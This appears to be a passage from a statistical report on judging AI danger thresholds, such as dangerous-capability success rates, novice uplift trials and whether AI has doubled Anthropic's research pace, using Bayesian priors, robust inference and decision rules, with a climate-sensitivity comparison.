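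AI could also have a large effect on research even if its workplace horizon is short, because it may save much time by doing many short tasks while people handle the long ones. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses, is therefore compatible with Naam's figures. Workplace success rates are better evidence than benchmarks of how much of a company's present work AI can do alone, but they do not show how high the rates must be, or at what task length, before the company no longer needs its programmers.

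## Danger thresholds judged from few or indirect observations

An AI developer with a safety framework has to make a yes-or-no decision about each new system, often with evidence as thin as that of a forecaster who doesn't know what level of capability an event requires. The forecaster can publish a range of dates, but the developer has to decide whether to add safeguards, such as tighter security or filters on users' requests. It tests its systems for each dangerous ability the framework names, and adds the safeguards once a system has the ability or the developer can no longer rule it out.

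Anthropic has relied less on fixed rules for its decisions since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic is to publish a risk report on the threats, evidence and safeguards every three to six months.

Test results often don't show whether a system has crossed a threshold. A system that fails every attempt at a dangerous task during testing might still succeed once in fifty tries. Tests are also usually easier than the real task, so a system that passes all of them might still be unable to cause the harm in question.

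### No successes in ten attempts

Suppose a system fails all ten of its independent attempts at a dangerous task. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 100% at p = 0 and still 60% at p = 5%.

Two analysts interpret the result with different priors from the beta family, a standard choice for unknown rates. The first uses Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally probable. The second uses Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1% and fits a belief that success is rare. After n failures and no successes, a Beta(1, b) prior becomes Beta(1, b + n), with

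mean = 1 / (b + n + 1) and 95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/(b + n)).

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate after n straight failures, without using a prior. The limit is the success rate p at which n straight failures would still happen 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is roughly 3/n.

| Failures in a row | Uniform prior: mean | Upper bound | Beta(1, 99): mean | Upper bound | Rule of three |
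|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 1.0% | 3.0% | – |
| 10 | 8.3% | 24% | 0.9% | 2.7% | 30% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 2.9% | 0.50% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.09% | 0.27% | 0.30% |

The rule of three is rough for ten attempts, where the exact limit is 26%. The uniform prior gives a similar upper bound because it affects this bound as one extra failure would. The second analyst's estimate is prior-dominated, meaning it would have been almost the same without the test. The first analyst's mean also depends a good deal on the prior. Under the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a success and half a failure to the data, the mean would be 4.5% instead of 8.3%.

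The two means come within 10% of each other only after 978 failures in a row, but the analysts can agree on a decision much sooner. Suppose the framework requires safeguards when the success rate exceeds 5%, and omitting necessary safeguards is 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones. The company should then add safeguards whenever the probability that the rate exceeds 5% is above 1/21, or 4.8%. After ten failures, this probability is 57% under the uniform prior and 0.4% under the other, so the analysts recommend opposite decisions. After 59 failures, both would recommend leaving the safeguards out.

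A low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. After the ten failures, the first analyst puts the probability of at least one success in the next hundred attempts at 90%, and the second puts it at 48%.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that extends a test when successes seem rare. The program normally stops once the 97% credible interval for the success rate is narrow enough, for instance 5 percentage points wide. If the estimated rate is below 1%, the program multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with that limit. For a system with no successes and a uniform prior, this would raise the number of attempts from 81 to 416.

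These numbers assume independent attempts. If attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand of them are only about as informative about similar tasks as ten independent attempts. Failures also depend on the tools and instructions evaluators gave the system, and an attacker may have better ones.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Testing whether AI helps people do something dangerous is slow, because each observation requires a person and a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of virology procedures. One group could use AI systems from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

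Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 2.8, so the result is consistent with anything from a large reduction in completions to a near-tripling.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the separate tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated a 1.4-fold uplift in success on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Such a model usually needs one prior for the typical effect and another for how much the effect varies between tasks. With so few tasks, the data contain little information about this variation, so the second prior can matter a great deal. The interval for the typical effect is narrower if that prior favors small differences between tasks than if it allows large ones.

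The first prior, if it centers on no effect, pulls the estimate toward 1. How strongly it does so depends on its width. On a logarithmic scale, the published interval matches a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the formulas for normal distributions show what the data alone would have implied under two possible priors:

| Standard deviation of the prior, in log uplift | Weight on the data | Uplift from the data alone | Probability of uplift above 2, from the data alone |
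|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.45 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.76 | 38% |

The published interval implies a probability of about 13% that AI more than doubles performance on a typical task, and 85% that it helps at all. If a framework set its threshold at a twofold uplift, the trial would not show whether AI had crossed it. Under the costs assumed earlier, a 13% probability would be enough to justify safeguards, but this estimate comes from the upper tail and could depend heavily on the prior.

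A threshold might instead apply to completing the whole sequence of tasks. If success on each task were independent, a 1.4-fold uplift on each of three tasks would multiply the completion rate by 2.7. The ends of the interval for that uplift would multiply it by 0.4 and 18. The participants' completion rates show no such gain, but nine completions are too few to rule it out. Conclusions about systems released since the trial also require an assumption about how much more they help.

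### From a benchmark score to a risk

Because such trials are rare, analysts often ask experts to estimate risk from benchmark scores. They divide a scenario, such as a cyberattack on a bank, into steps. They show the experts what a system with a given score can do and ask how likely an attacker using it would be to complete each step. Repeating this for several scores gives a curve that converts scores into risk.

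With s for the system's true score and y for its test results, the estimated risk is

p(harm | y) = ∫ p(harm | s) p(s | y) ds.

The test results affect only p(s | y), the analyst's knowledge of the score. The conversion from score to harm, p(harm | s), comes from the experts, so more benchmark questions cannot correct it. This has the same structure as Dawid's definition of non-identification, with the experts' curve as the prior.

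Suppose a system scores 60% on a test, give or take 3 percentage points. One expert estimates that an attacker using the system has an 8% chance of success, and another estimates 25%. Both think each extra point of score adds 0.2 percentage points to that chance. The error in the score then changes either estimate by only 0.6 points, while the experts differ by 17. Averaging ten experts' estimates would give a more stable number, but experts who have all read the same studies may share the same mistake.

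Experts can base the lower part of the curve on past attacks and on trials like the one with novices. The part that matters for a danger threshold usually lies above the scores of any system attackers have used, so experts have to extrapolate there.

### A doubling in the pace of research

Anthropic can observe its own research, which seems to make its threshold for research acceleration easier to judge. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that AI systems had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work by February 2026. Anthropic's determination for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

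Even if all 16 surveyed employees had placed the system below the threshold, the upper bound on the share of similar employees who disagreed would be 16% under a uniform prior. That share would measure opinion, not the pace of research. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its size and framing, but, based on other evidence, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. METR also objected that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

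In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism seems right, since an estimate so close to the cutoff cannot show which side the true value is on.

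In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

METR published its own assessment on November 5, after working with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer systems that Anthropic had not released.

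The estimate depends on how one analyzes the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included systems from all developers. METR suggested that the latter figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its systems' abilities, or because other developers tune their systems more closely to benchmarks.

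Still, the scores contain information about the total speed-up. Suppose one forecaster's prior is centered on 1.2, with a 95% range from 0.8 to 1.8, and another's is centered on 2 and equally wide in proportion. If METR's interval describes the likelihood, their estimates become 1.6 and 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own staff had not expected much acceleration, and most of those on the project now think the pace has roughly doubled.

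### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A doubling caused by AI is a different quantity from a doubling in total. One way to define it is

speed-up due to AI = observed pace / pace without AI,

where both paces are multiples of the pace before October 2025. The table combines METR's estimate and the ends of its interval with four assumptions about the pace without AI:

| Pace without AI | Observed pace 1.5 | Observed pace 1.9 | Observed pace 2.8 |
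|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Benchmark scores can narrow down the columns but not the rows, because every row in a column predicts the same scores. An analyst therefore cannot determine AI's contribution from these scores, however many there are. That contribution could even exceed the total speed-up if progress without AI would have slowed, for instance because new ideas were getting harder to find.

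CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but cautioned that this figure was uncertain. If the other 20% would have happened anyway, the pace without AI would be about 1.18 times the earlier pace, and the speed-up due to AI about 1.6. METR's central figures therefore put the effect of AI below a doubling. But METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3, so the effect of AI could fall on either side of that cutoff.

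Other evidence has to determine the row. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, one rival explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are another. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. But they first appeared in late 2024, within the period METR used as its baseline, so they can explain a further speed-up since October 2025 only if the gains from them have grown. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

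Compute for experiments raises another difficulty. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If AI labor alone made progress 1.9 times as fast, it must have made total research labor 3.2 times as large. But Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. If labor and compute both grew 1.9-fold, progress would also be 1.9 times as fast, and the growth in labor alone would make it 1.42 times as fast. That gain of 0.42 is 47% of the total increase of 0.9, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half.

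This correction depends on what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could credit AI with the whole speed-up, though the scores would be the same under either definition.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal system gave much higher estimates, putting their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the company. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold increase in labor with unchanged compute would make progress 3.9 times as fast. That is well above the observed pace, which also suggests that the answers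 are weak evidence.

Anthropic also tracks how much research its AI does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index that counts AI as leading a task if the AI does most of the work from a high-level prompt, under human oversight. If the 26% of tasks that Claude leads took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If the rest also took half as long, it would be 2.7 times as fast. To convert the index into a speed-up, an analyst must therefore know how much AI helps with the other 74%.

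### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives some support to Ajeya Cotra's view that Anthropic seems to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR considered it plausible that the systems Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed an early warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those systems was low, but it also thought the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports.

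The case for treating the threshold as crossed is strongest if the threshold is meant to give early warning, because a company that waits until it is nearly certain of a doubling will get the warning late. If a missed crossing would do much more harm than a false alarm, even a modest probability is enough to act on, as in the example with ten failures.

The case against rests on the words "sustained" and "attributable to AI" in Anthropic's September finding. METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, so AI was the main cause for less than a year. METR's conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks, and its researchers understood that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share of the speed-up would strengthen this case, though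 that argument is about what caused the speed-up, not about Anthropic's policy.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising a report on where the company stands against its policy.

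METR's published figures support a total speed-up near 2 well, but they show only that a doubling due to AI alone is possible. METR based its conclusions largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders have to judge METR's reliability instead. Suppose a reader thinks METR would reach its present view 80% of the time if AI had doubled the pace and 40% of the time if it had not. METR's view should then double the reader's odds that AI doubled the pace, raising a 20% probability to 33% or a 60% probability to 75%. A reader who thinks METR is better than this at telling the two cases apart should move further, but the published figures don't help much in choosing the two percentages.

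## What may be claimed, and how to get better evidence

Two readers can accept all of METR's published figures and still disagree about whether AI alone has doubled Anthropic's pace of research, because each has to assume what the pace would have been without AI. Statisticians have long disagreed about how much to trust a probability that depends this heavily on an assumption.

Some treat a prior-dominated estimate as a coherent statement of belief, which is why Lindley saw no real difficulty in non-identified parameters. A company has to make decisions about its new system, and those decisions rest on assumptions whether or not it states a prior. Others object that readers will mistake a published probability for a measurement. This objection is stronger when the developer that chooses the prior also wants to release the system.

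Gustafson gives a way to test the first argument. Suppose analysts face many problems of the same kind, in which the true values follow some distribution, and score their estimates by average squared error. The posterior mean has the lowest possible average error when the prior matches that distribution. A prior that doesn't match it reduces accuracy, and if the parameter is non-identified, more data cannot eliminate the loss. In the earlier example where the data reveal only a + b, an analyst with independent standard normal priors and unlimited data has an average squared error of 0.5 for a if the priors match reality, but 1.5 if a really averages 1 and b averages −1. The accuracy of a prior-dominated estimate therefore depends largely on how well grounded its prior is.

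### A decision that flips and one that does not

In the earlier example, a system with a slope of 1 passed five 16-hour tasks. One analyst gave equal prior probability to five horizons from 4 to 1,024 hours, and the other halved the probability for each longer horizon.

Suppose the company should have a person review the system's work if the system's horizon exceeds 16 hours. The analysts put the probability that it does at 98% and 94%, so both recommend the review unless an unnecessary review is more than 14 times as bad as a missing one. Their probabilities were 60% and 23% before the test, so their agreement comes from the test results.

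Now suppose the company needs tighter security if the horizon is 1,024 hours, which the first analyst gives a probability of 46% and the second 23%. If leaving out necessary security is twice as bad as adding unnecessary security, the company should add it whenever the probability exceeds one third, so the first analyst would add it and the second would not. If leaving it out is 20 times as bad, the cutoff is 4.8% and both would add it. The two priors lead to different decisions only if leaving it out is between about 1.2 and 3.3 times as bad.

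The critics are right about the security decision at a ratio of two, where anyone who reports 46% and recommends tighter security is relying mostly on a prior. Their objection is weak at a ratio of 20, or against the decision about review. A prior-dominated number can support a decision if every defensible prior leads to the same one. If defensible priors lead to different decisions, the analyst should report that and say which assumption causes the difference.

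### What to publish

Printing the prior next to the posterior shows readers how much the test changed. For the five passes, it looks like this:

| Claim about the horizon | Equal prior, before | After | Halving prior, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 16 hours | 60% | 98% | 23% | 94% |
| 256 hours or more | 40% | 82% | 10% | 61% |
| 1,024 hours | 20% | 46% | 3% | 23% |
| 1,024 hours, if it is at least 256 | 50% | 56% | 33% | 39% |

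The probability of 1,024 hours more than doubles under both priors, but the bottom row shows that this is mostly because the test ruled out short horizons.

A one-sided bound, such as the 19.5 hours for the five passes with a slope of 1, needs no prior. METR reported this kind of bound for Claude Mythos Preview. But systems with horizons of 20 hours and 2,000 hours can get the same bound, and readers may mistake it for an estimate.

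When a decision depends on the upper end, the analyst can refit the model under several priors and report all the results. Publishing the likelihood of each candidate value helps even more, because readers can then multiply it by their own priors. For the five passes, this means publishing only five numbers.

### Varying only what the data cannot revise

After trying four priors, we still don't know whether a fifth would change the answer. For partly identified parameters, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, address this by using a whole class of priors. They split the prior into a part that the data revise, which covers the quantities the data identify, and a part that no amount of data can revise, which covers the parameter of interest given those quantities. They keep a single prior for the first part and allow every prior for the second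 that stays within the identified set.

In the HIV survey, the second part is the prior for the fraction of missing results that are positive. With Gustafson's uniform prior on the four combinations, the posterior mean for prevalence is 6.7% if that fraction is zero and 11.5% if it is one. Any other prior for the fraction gives a mean in between, so the analyst reports the whole range. Gustafson's single figure of 9.1% is the midpoint of that range.

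The method also gives limits for the probability of a claim:

lower probability = P(every value in the identified set satisfies the claim | y)

upper probability = P(at least one value in the identified set satisfies the claim | y).

We can calculate these limits for the claim that AI alone more than doubled Anthropic's pace. We treat METR's estimate of the observed pace (1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8) as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and assume only that the pace without AI was between 0.8 and 1.5. For the claim to be true, the observed pace must be above 3 if the pace without AI was 1.5, or above 1.6 if it was 0.8. The probability that AI more than doubled the pace is therefore anywhere from almost zero to 86%.

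If other evidence put the pace without AI between 1.0 and 1.2, the range would narrow to 7–37%. Benchmark scores cannot justify those tighter limits, but an experiment in which randomly chosen teams worked without AI for a few months might. Such an experiment would miss effects that spread between teams.

A draft of the same paper, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), applies the method to the effect of monetary policy on economic output. In one version of the model, the ordinary 90% credible interval for output two and a half years after a policy shock runs from −0.40% to −0.01%, which suggests a fall. The robust interval, which holds at least 90% of the probability under every permitted prior, runs from −0.50% to 0.13%, which includes zero. But a fall has at least a 75% probability under every permitted prior, so the analyst can still claim that a fall is likely without defending any one prior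 for the part that the data cannot revise.

In the reported cases, the ordinary intervals are 11–52% shorter than the robust ones. The extra precision came from a prior that the data could not revise. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that such priors also supplied much of the apparent information in some other applications.

Allowing every prior can be too cautious. The upper limit of the range assumes that all 36 missing HIV results were positive, which few people would believe. In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) argue that a single prior and complete ambiguity can both represent a researcher's knowledge badly, and they propose a framework in between.

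### Why ordinary credible intervals are too narrow

In a much larger HIV survey with the same proportions, the posterior under the uniform prior would spread evenly across the identified set, from 6.6% to 11.2%. A 95% credible interval would run from about 6.7% to 11.1%, leaving out 2.5% of the probability at each end. If every missing result were positive, the true prevalence would be 11.2%, and the interval would miss it in almost every survey of that size.

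Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that this happens generally. In large samples, a Bayesian set of the most probable values leaves out parts of the estimated identified set. Frequentist confidence sets must extend beyond the edges of the estimated set to cover the true value wherever it lies, because those edges are themselves estimates.

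In the actual HIV survey, sampling error makes the problem hard to see. The ordinary 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 12.5%, which is wider than the range of posterior means. The robust interval is wider still, at about 5% to 14%. Giacomini and Kitagawa also find that the ordinary interval is wider than the range of posterior means in the versions of their economic model with the narrowest identified sets.

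*Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) explains that Bayesians and frequentists can agree if they estimate the identified set itself. An analyst can find a credible region for the quantities the data identify, then report every parameter value compatible with some point in that region. In large samples and under standard conditions, the reported values cover both the identified set and the true value with at least the stated probability.

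### Deciding with a range of probabilities

A company may have to act on a probability range such as 7–37%. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021) review methods for such decisions in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*. A common approach is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Suppose the range is for the probability that safeguards are needed, and the loss is 1 for adding them unnecessarily and 2 for leaving them out when they are needed. Adding them has a worst-case expected loss of 0.93, when the probability is 7%. Leaving them out has a worst case of 0.74, when it is 37%, so under this rule the company would leave them out.

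Now suppose that crossing the threshold also causes a loss of 5 that the safeguards don't affect. The worst cases become 2.48 with safeguards and 2.59 without, so the rule recommends adding them, although they are no more useful than before. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of rules based on loss. It uses regret instead, which is how much more an action loses than the best action in the same situation. The extra 5 then cancels, and the company leaves the safeguards out with or without the extra loss. Both rules depend on the two ends of the range, so a company that sets the range too wide will plan for cases nobody believes in.

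### A precedent from climate science

Climate scientists faced a similar problem with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In the simplest model,

S = F / λ,

where S is the sensitivity, F is the extra heating from the doubling, and λ is the additional heat the Earth loses for each degree of warming. A small λ means a large S, so if the evidence leaves small values of λ open, it barely limits S from above.

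Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005) studied how such estimates depend on the prior in *Constraining climate forecasts*. A researcher who disputed other parts of the paper credited it, in the blog post *comment on frame et al* (2006), with showing that the prior can matter a great deal when the evidence is weak. Several priors that seemed natural ways to express ignorance gave markedly different results.

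The effect on the upper limit is easy to reproduce with invented evidence. Let F be 4 watts per square meter, and let the evidence put λ at 1.3 with a standard error of either 0.4 or 0.2. The table gives the value that S stays below with 95% probability:

| Prior | Standard error 0.4 | Standard error 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in λ, with S up to 20°C | 6.1°C | 4.1°C |
| Flat in S, up to 10°C | 8.4°C | 4.5°C |
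| Flat in S, up to 20°C | 14.0°C | 4.5°C |

With the weaker evidence, the upper limit depends mostly on the prior. Better evidence reduces the effect of choosing a different prior to less than half a degree, and where the flat prior in S ends no longer matters.

The blogger and a colleague later rejected uniform priors on climate sensitivity. A prior flat between 0 and 20°C assigns 70% probability to values above 6°C before anyone looks at the evidence, so it is far from neutral. Many published estimates had left more than a 5% probability above 6°C, but the two argued that reasonable assumptions put the upper 95% limit close to 4°C. Their objection to the uniform prior is convincing, but their own limit also depends on which assumptions count as reasonable.

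Further evidence did more than the argument about priors to settle the matter. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined research on feedback processes with the historical record and evidence from past climates. They found that a sensitivity below 2°C is hard to reconcile with any of the three. The amount of cooling at the height of the last ice age is strong evidence against values above 4.5°C, and the rest of the evidence combined also makes them relatively unlikely. Their baseline prior was flat in λ, and they tested how robust the result was. Both critics co-wrote the assessment, so it does not independently confirm their view.

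AI evaluators can combine different kinds of evidence, as climate scientists do, since a mistake that affects one kind may not affect the others. But evaluators have less time, because a developer may replace an AI system within months of its evaluation, while climate sensitivity stays much the same over the decades scientists spend studying it.

### Tasks the system can fail

The most direct way to put an upper bound on a system's time horizon is to find tasks it fails. Suppose the system that passed five 16-hour tasks attempts five 256-hour tasks and passes two. It has a 50% chance of passing each task if its horizon is 256 hours, and an 80% chance if its horizon is 1,024 hours. Two passes out of five are therefore 6.1 times as probable under the shorter horizon.

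| Horizon | Equal prior, after five passes | After all ten tasks | Halving prior, after five passes | After all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1.5% | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| 64 hours | 16% | 19% | 33% | 34% |
| 256 hours | 37% | 67% | 37% | 59% |
| 1,024 hours | 46% | 14% | 23% | 6% |

Both analysts now favor 256 hours. Where the list of candidates ends also matters little now. An analyst who adds 4,096 hours to the equal prior now gives it a probability of 0.5%, compared with 33% after the five passes.

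If missing security is twice as bad as unnecessary security, both analysts would now leave out the tighter security. They still disagree about some decisions, because the odds of 1,024 hours against 256 remain twice as high under the equal prior. If missing security is ten times as bad, the cutoff is 9%, and only the first analyst would add the tighter security. Better evidence has moved their disagreement to cases where missing security is between about 6 and 16 times as bad.

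The result still depends on the slope. With the equal prior, the probability of a 1,024-hour horizon is 37% if the slope is 0.5 and 0.5% if the slope is 2. But the usual likelihood cutoff now gives an upper limit of roughly 7,000 hours even when the slope can take any positive value, whereas it gave no upper limit with the five passes. With the slope fixed at 1, the interval runs from 47 to 1,200 hours.

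### What long tasks cost

Timing one skilled person on each of the five long tasks takes 1,280 hours, as much as timing eighty 16-hour tasks. If the slope were known to be 1, the eighty shorter tasks would be the better choice, because they would estimate a 256-hour horizon with a standard error of a factor of 1.6, compared with 2.4 for the five long ones. But if the slope is unknown, the shorter tasks could not determine the horizon. Long tasks are worth the effort because they test the system near the point where it succeeds half the time, so the estimate depends much less on how the curve extends beyond the data.

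Before running the long tasks, each analyst can calculate how likely each result is and how that result would change the decision about security. At a cost ratio of two, the analyst with the equal prior expects the test to reduce the average loss by 0.30 times the cost of unnecessary security. The other analyst expects a reduction of 0.27 times that cost. They disagree about what to do now, but both would pay for the test if it cost less than a quarter as much as unnecessary security.

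Evaluators don't need to know the threshold accurately to choose useful tasks. With a slope of 1, a task four times as long as the system's horizon provides 64% as much information about the horizon as a task of equal length to it, and a task 16 times as long provides 22%. Evaluators can therefore lengthen the tasks in large steps until the system fails about half of them, then add shorter and longer tasks to estimate the slope.

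Software can choose the tasks. Pilditch cites a method that cuts the number of test items by up to 90% by selecting the most informative ones for each system. Such methods usually need a bank of items whose difficulty is already known, which may not exist for a new benchmark or a dangerous capability. Evaluators can also save money by stopping early. In nine validation settings, the UK AI Security Institute's program would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions.

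Those settings used question sets and writing exercises, where repeating an item is cheap. In some agentic benchmarks, where the AI acts over many steps, a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in computation. Early stopping can free money for such tasks, but repeating existing tasks more efficiently cannot make up for a lack of tasks difficult enough to locate the threshold.

### Sharing parameters across systems

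When long tasks are too expensive, analysts can use results from other systems. For example, METR tested a common slope and found that it improved predictions. Partial pooling, a less drastic method, gives each system its own slope but pulls it toward the average. It works like the normal prior at the start of the report, except that the analyst estimates the prior's mean and spread from the other systems.

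Recall the system with a slope of 0.8 and a standard error of 0.5, whose horizon had no upper limit. Suppose the slopes of other systems average 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The weight on the system's own data is then

0.2² / (0.2² + 0.5²) = 0.14,

and the pooled slope is 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.19. Putting these values into the same calculation gives a horizon between 25 and 173 hours. The upper limit has appeared without a single new observation of the system, and 86% of the weight behind its slope comes from other systems.

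Pooling, like Nguyen and Fithian's shared curve, can fail if new training methods help mainly with long tasks. The new system's slope would then be shallower than the average, so the pooled upper limit would be too low.

Evaluators should publish the pooled and unpooled estimates together and state how much of the pooled slope comes from data on other systems. Testing the new system on a few tasks of a second, longer length would let them check whether its slope fits the common pattern.
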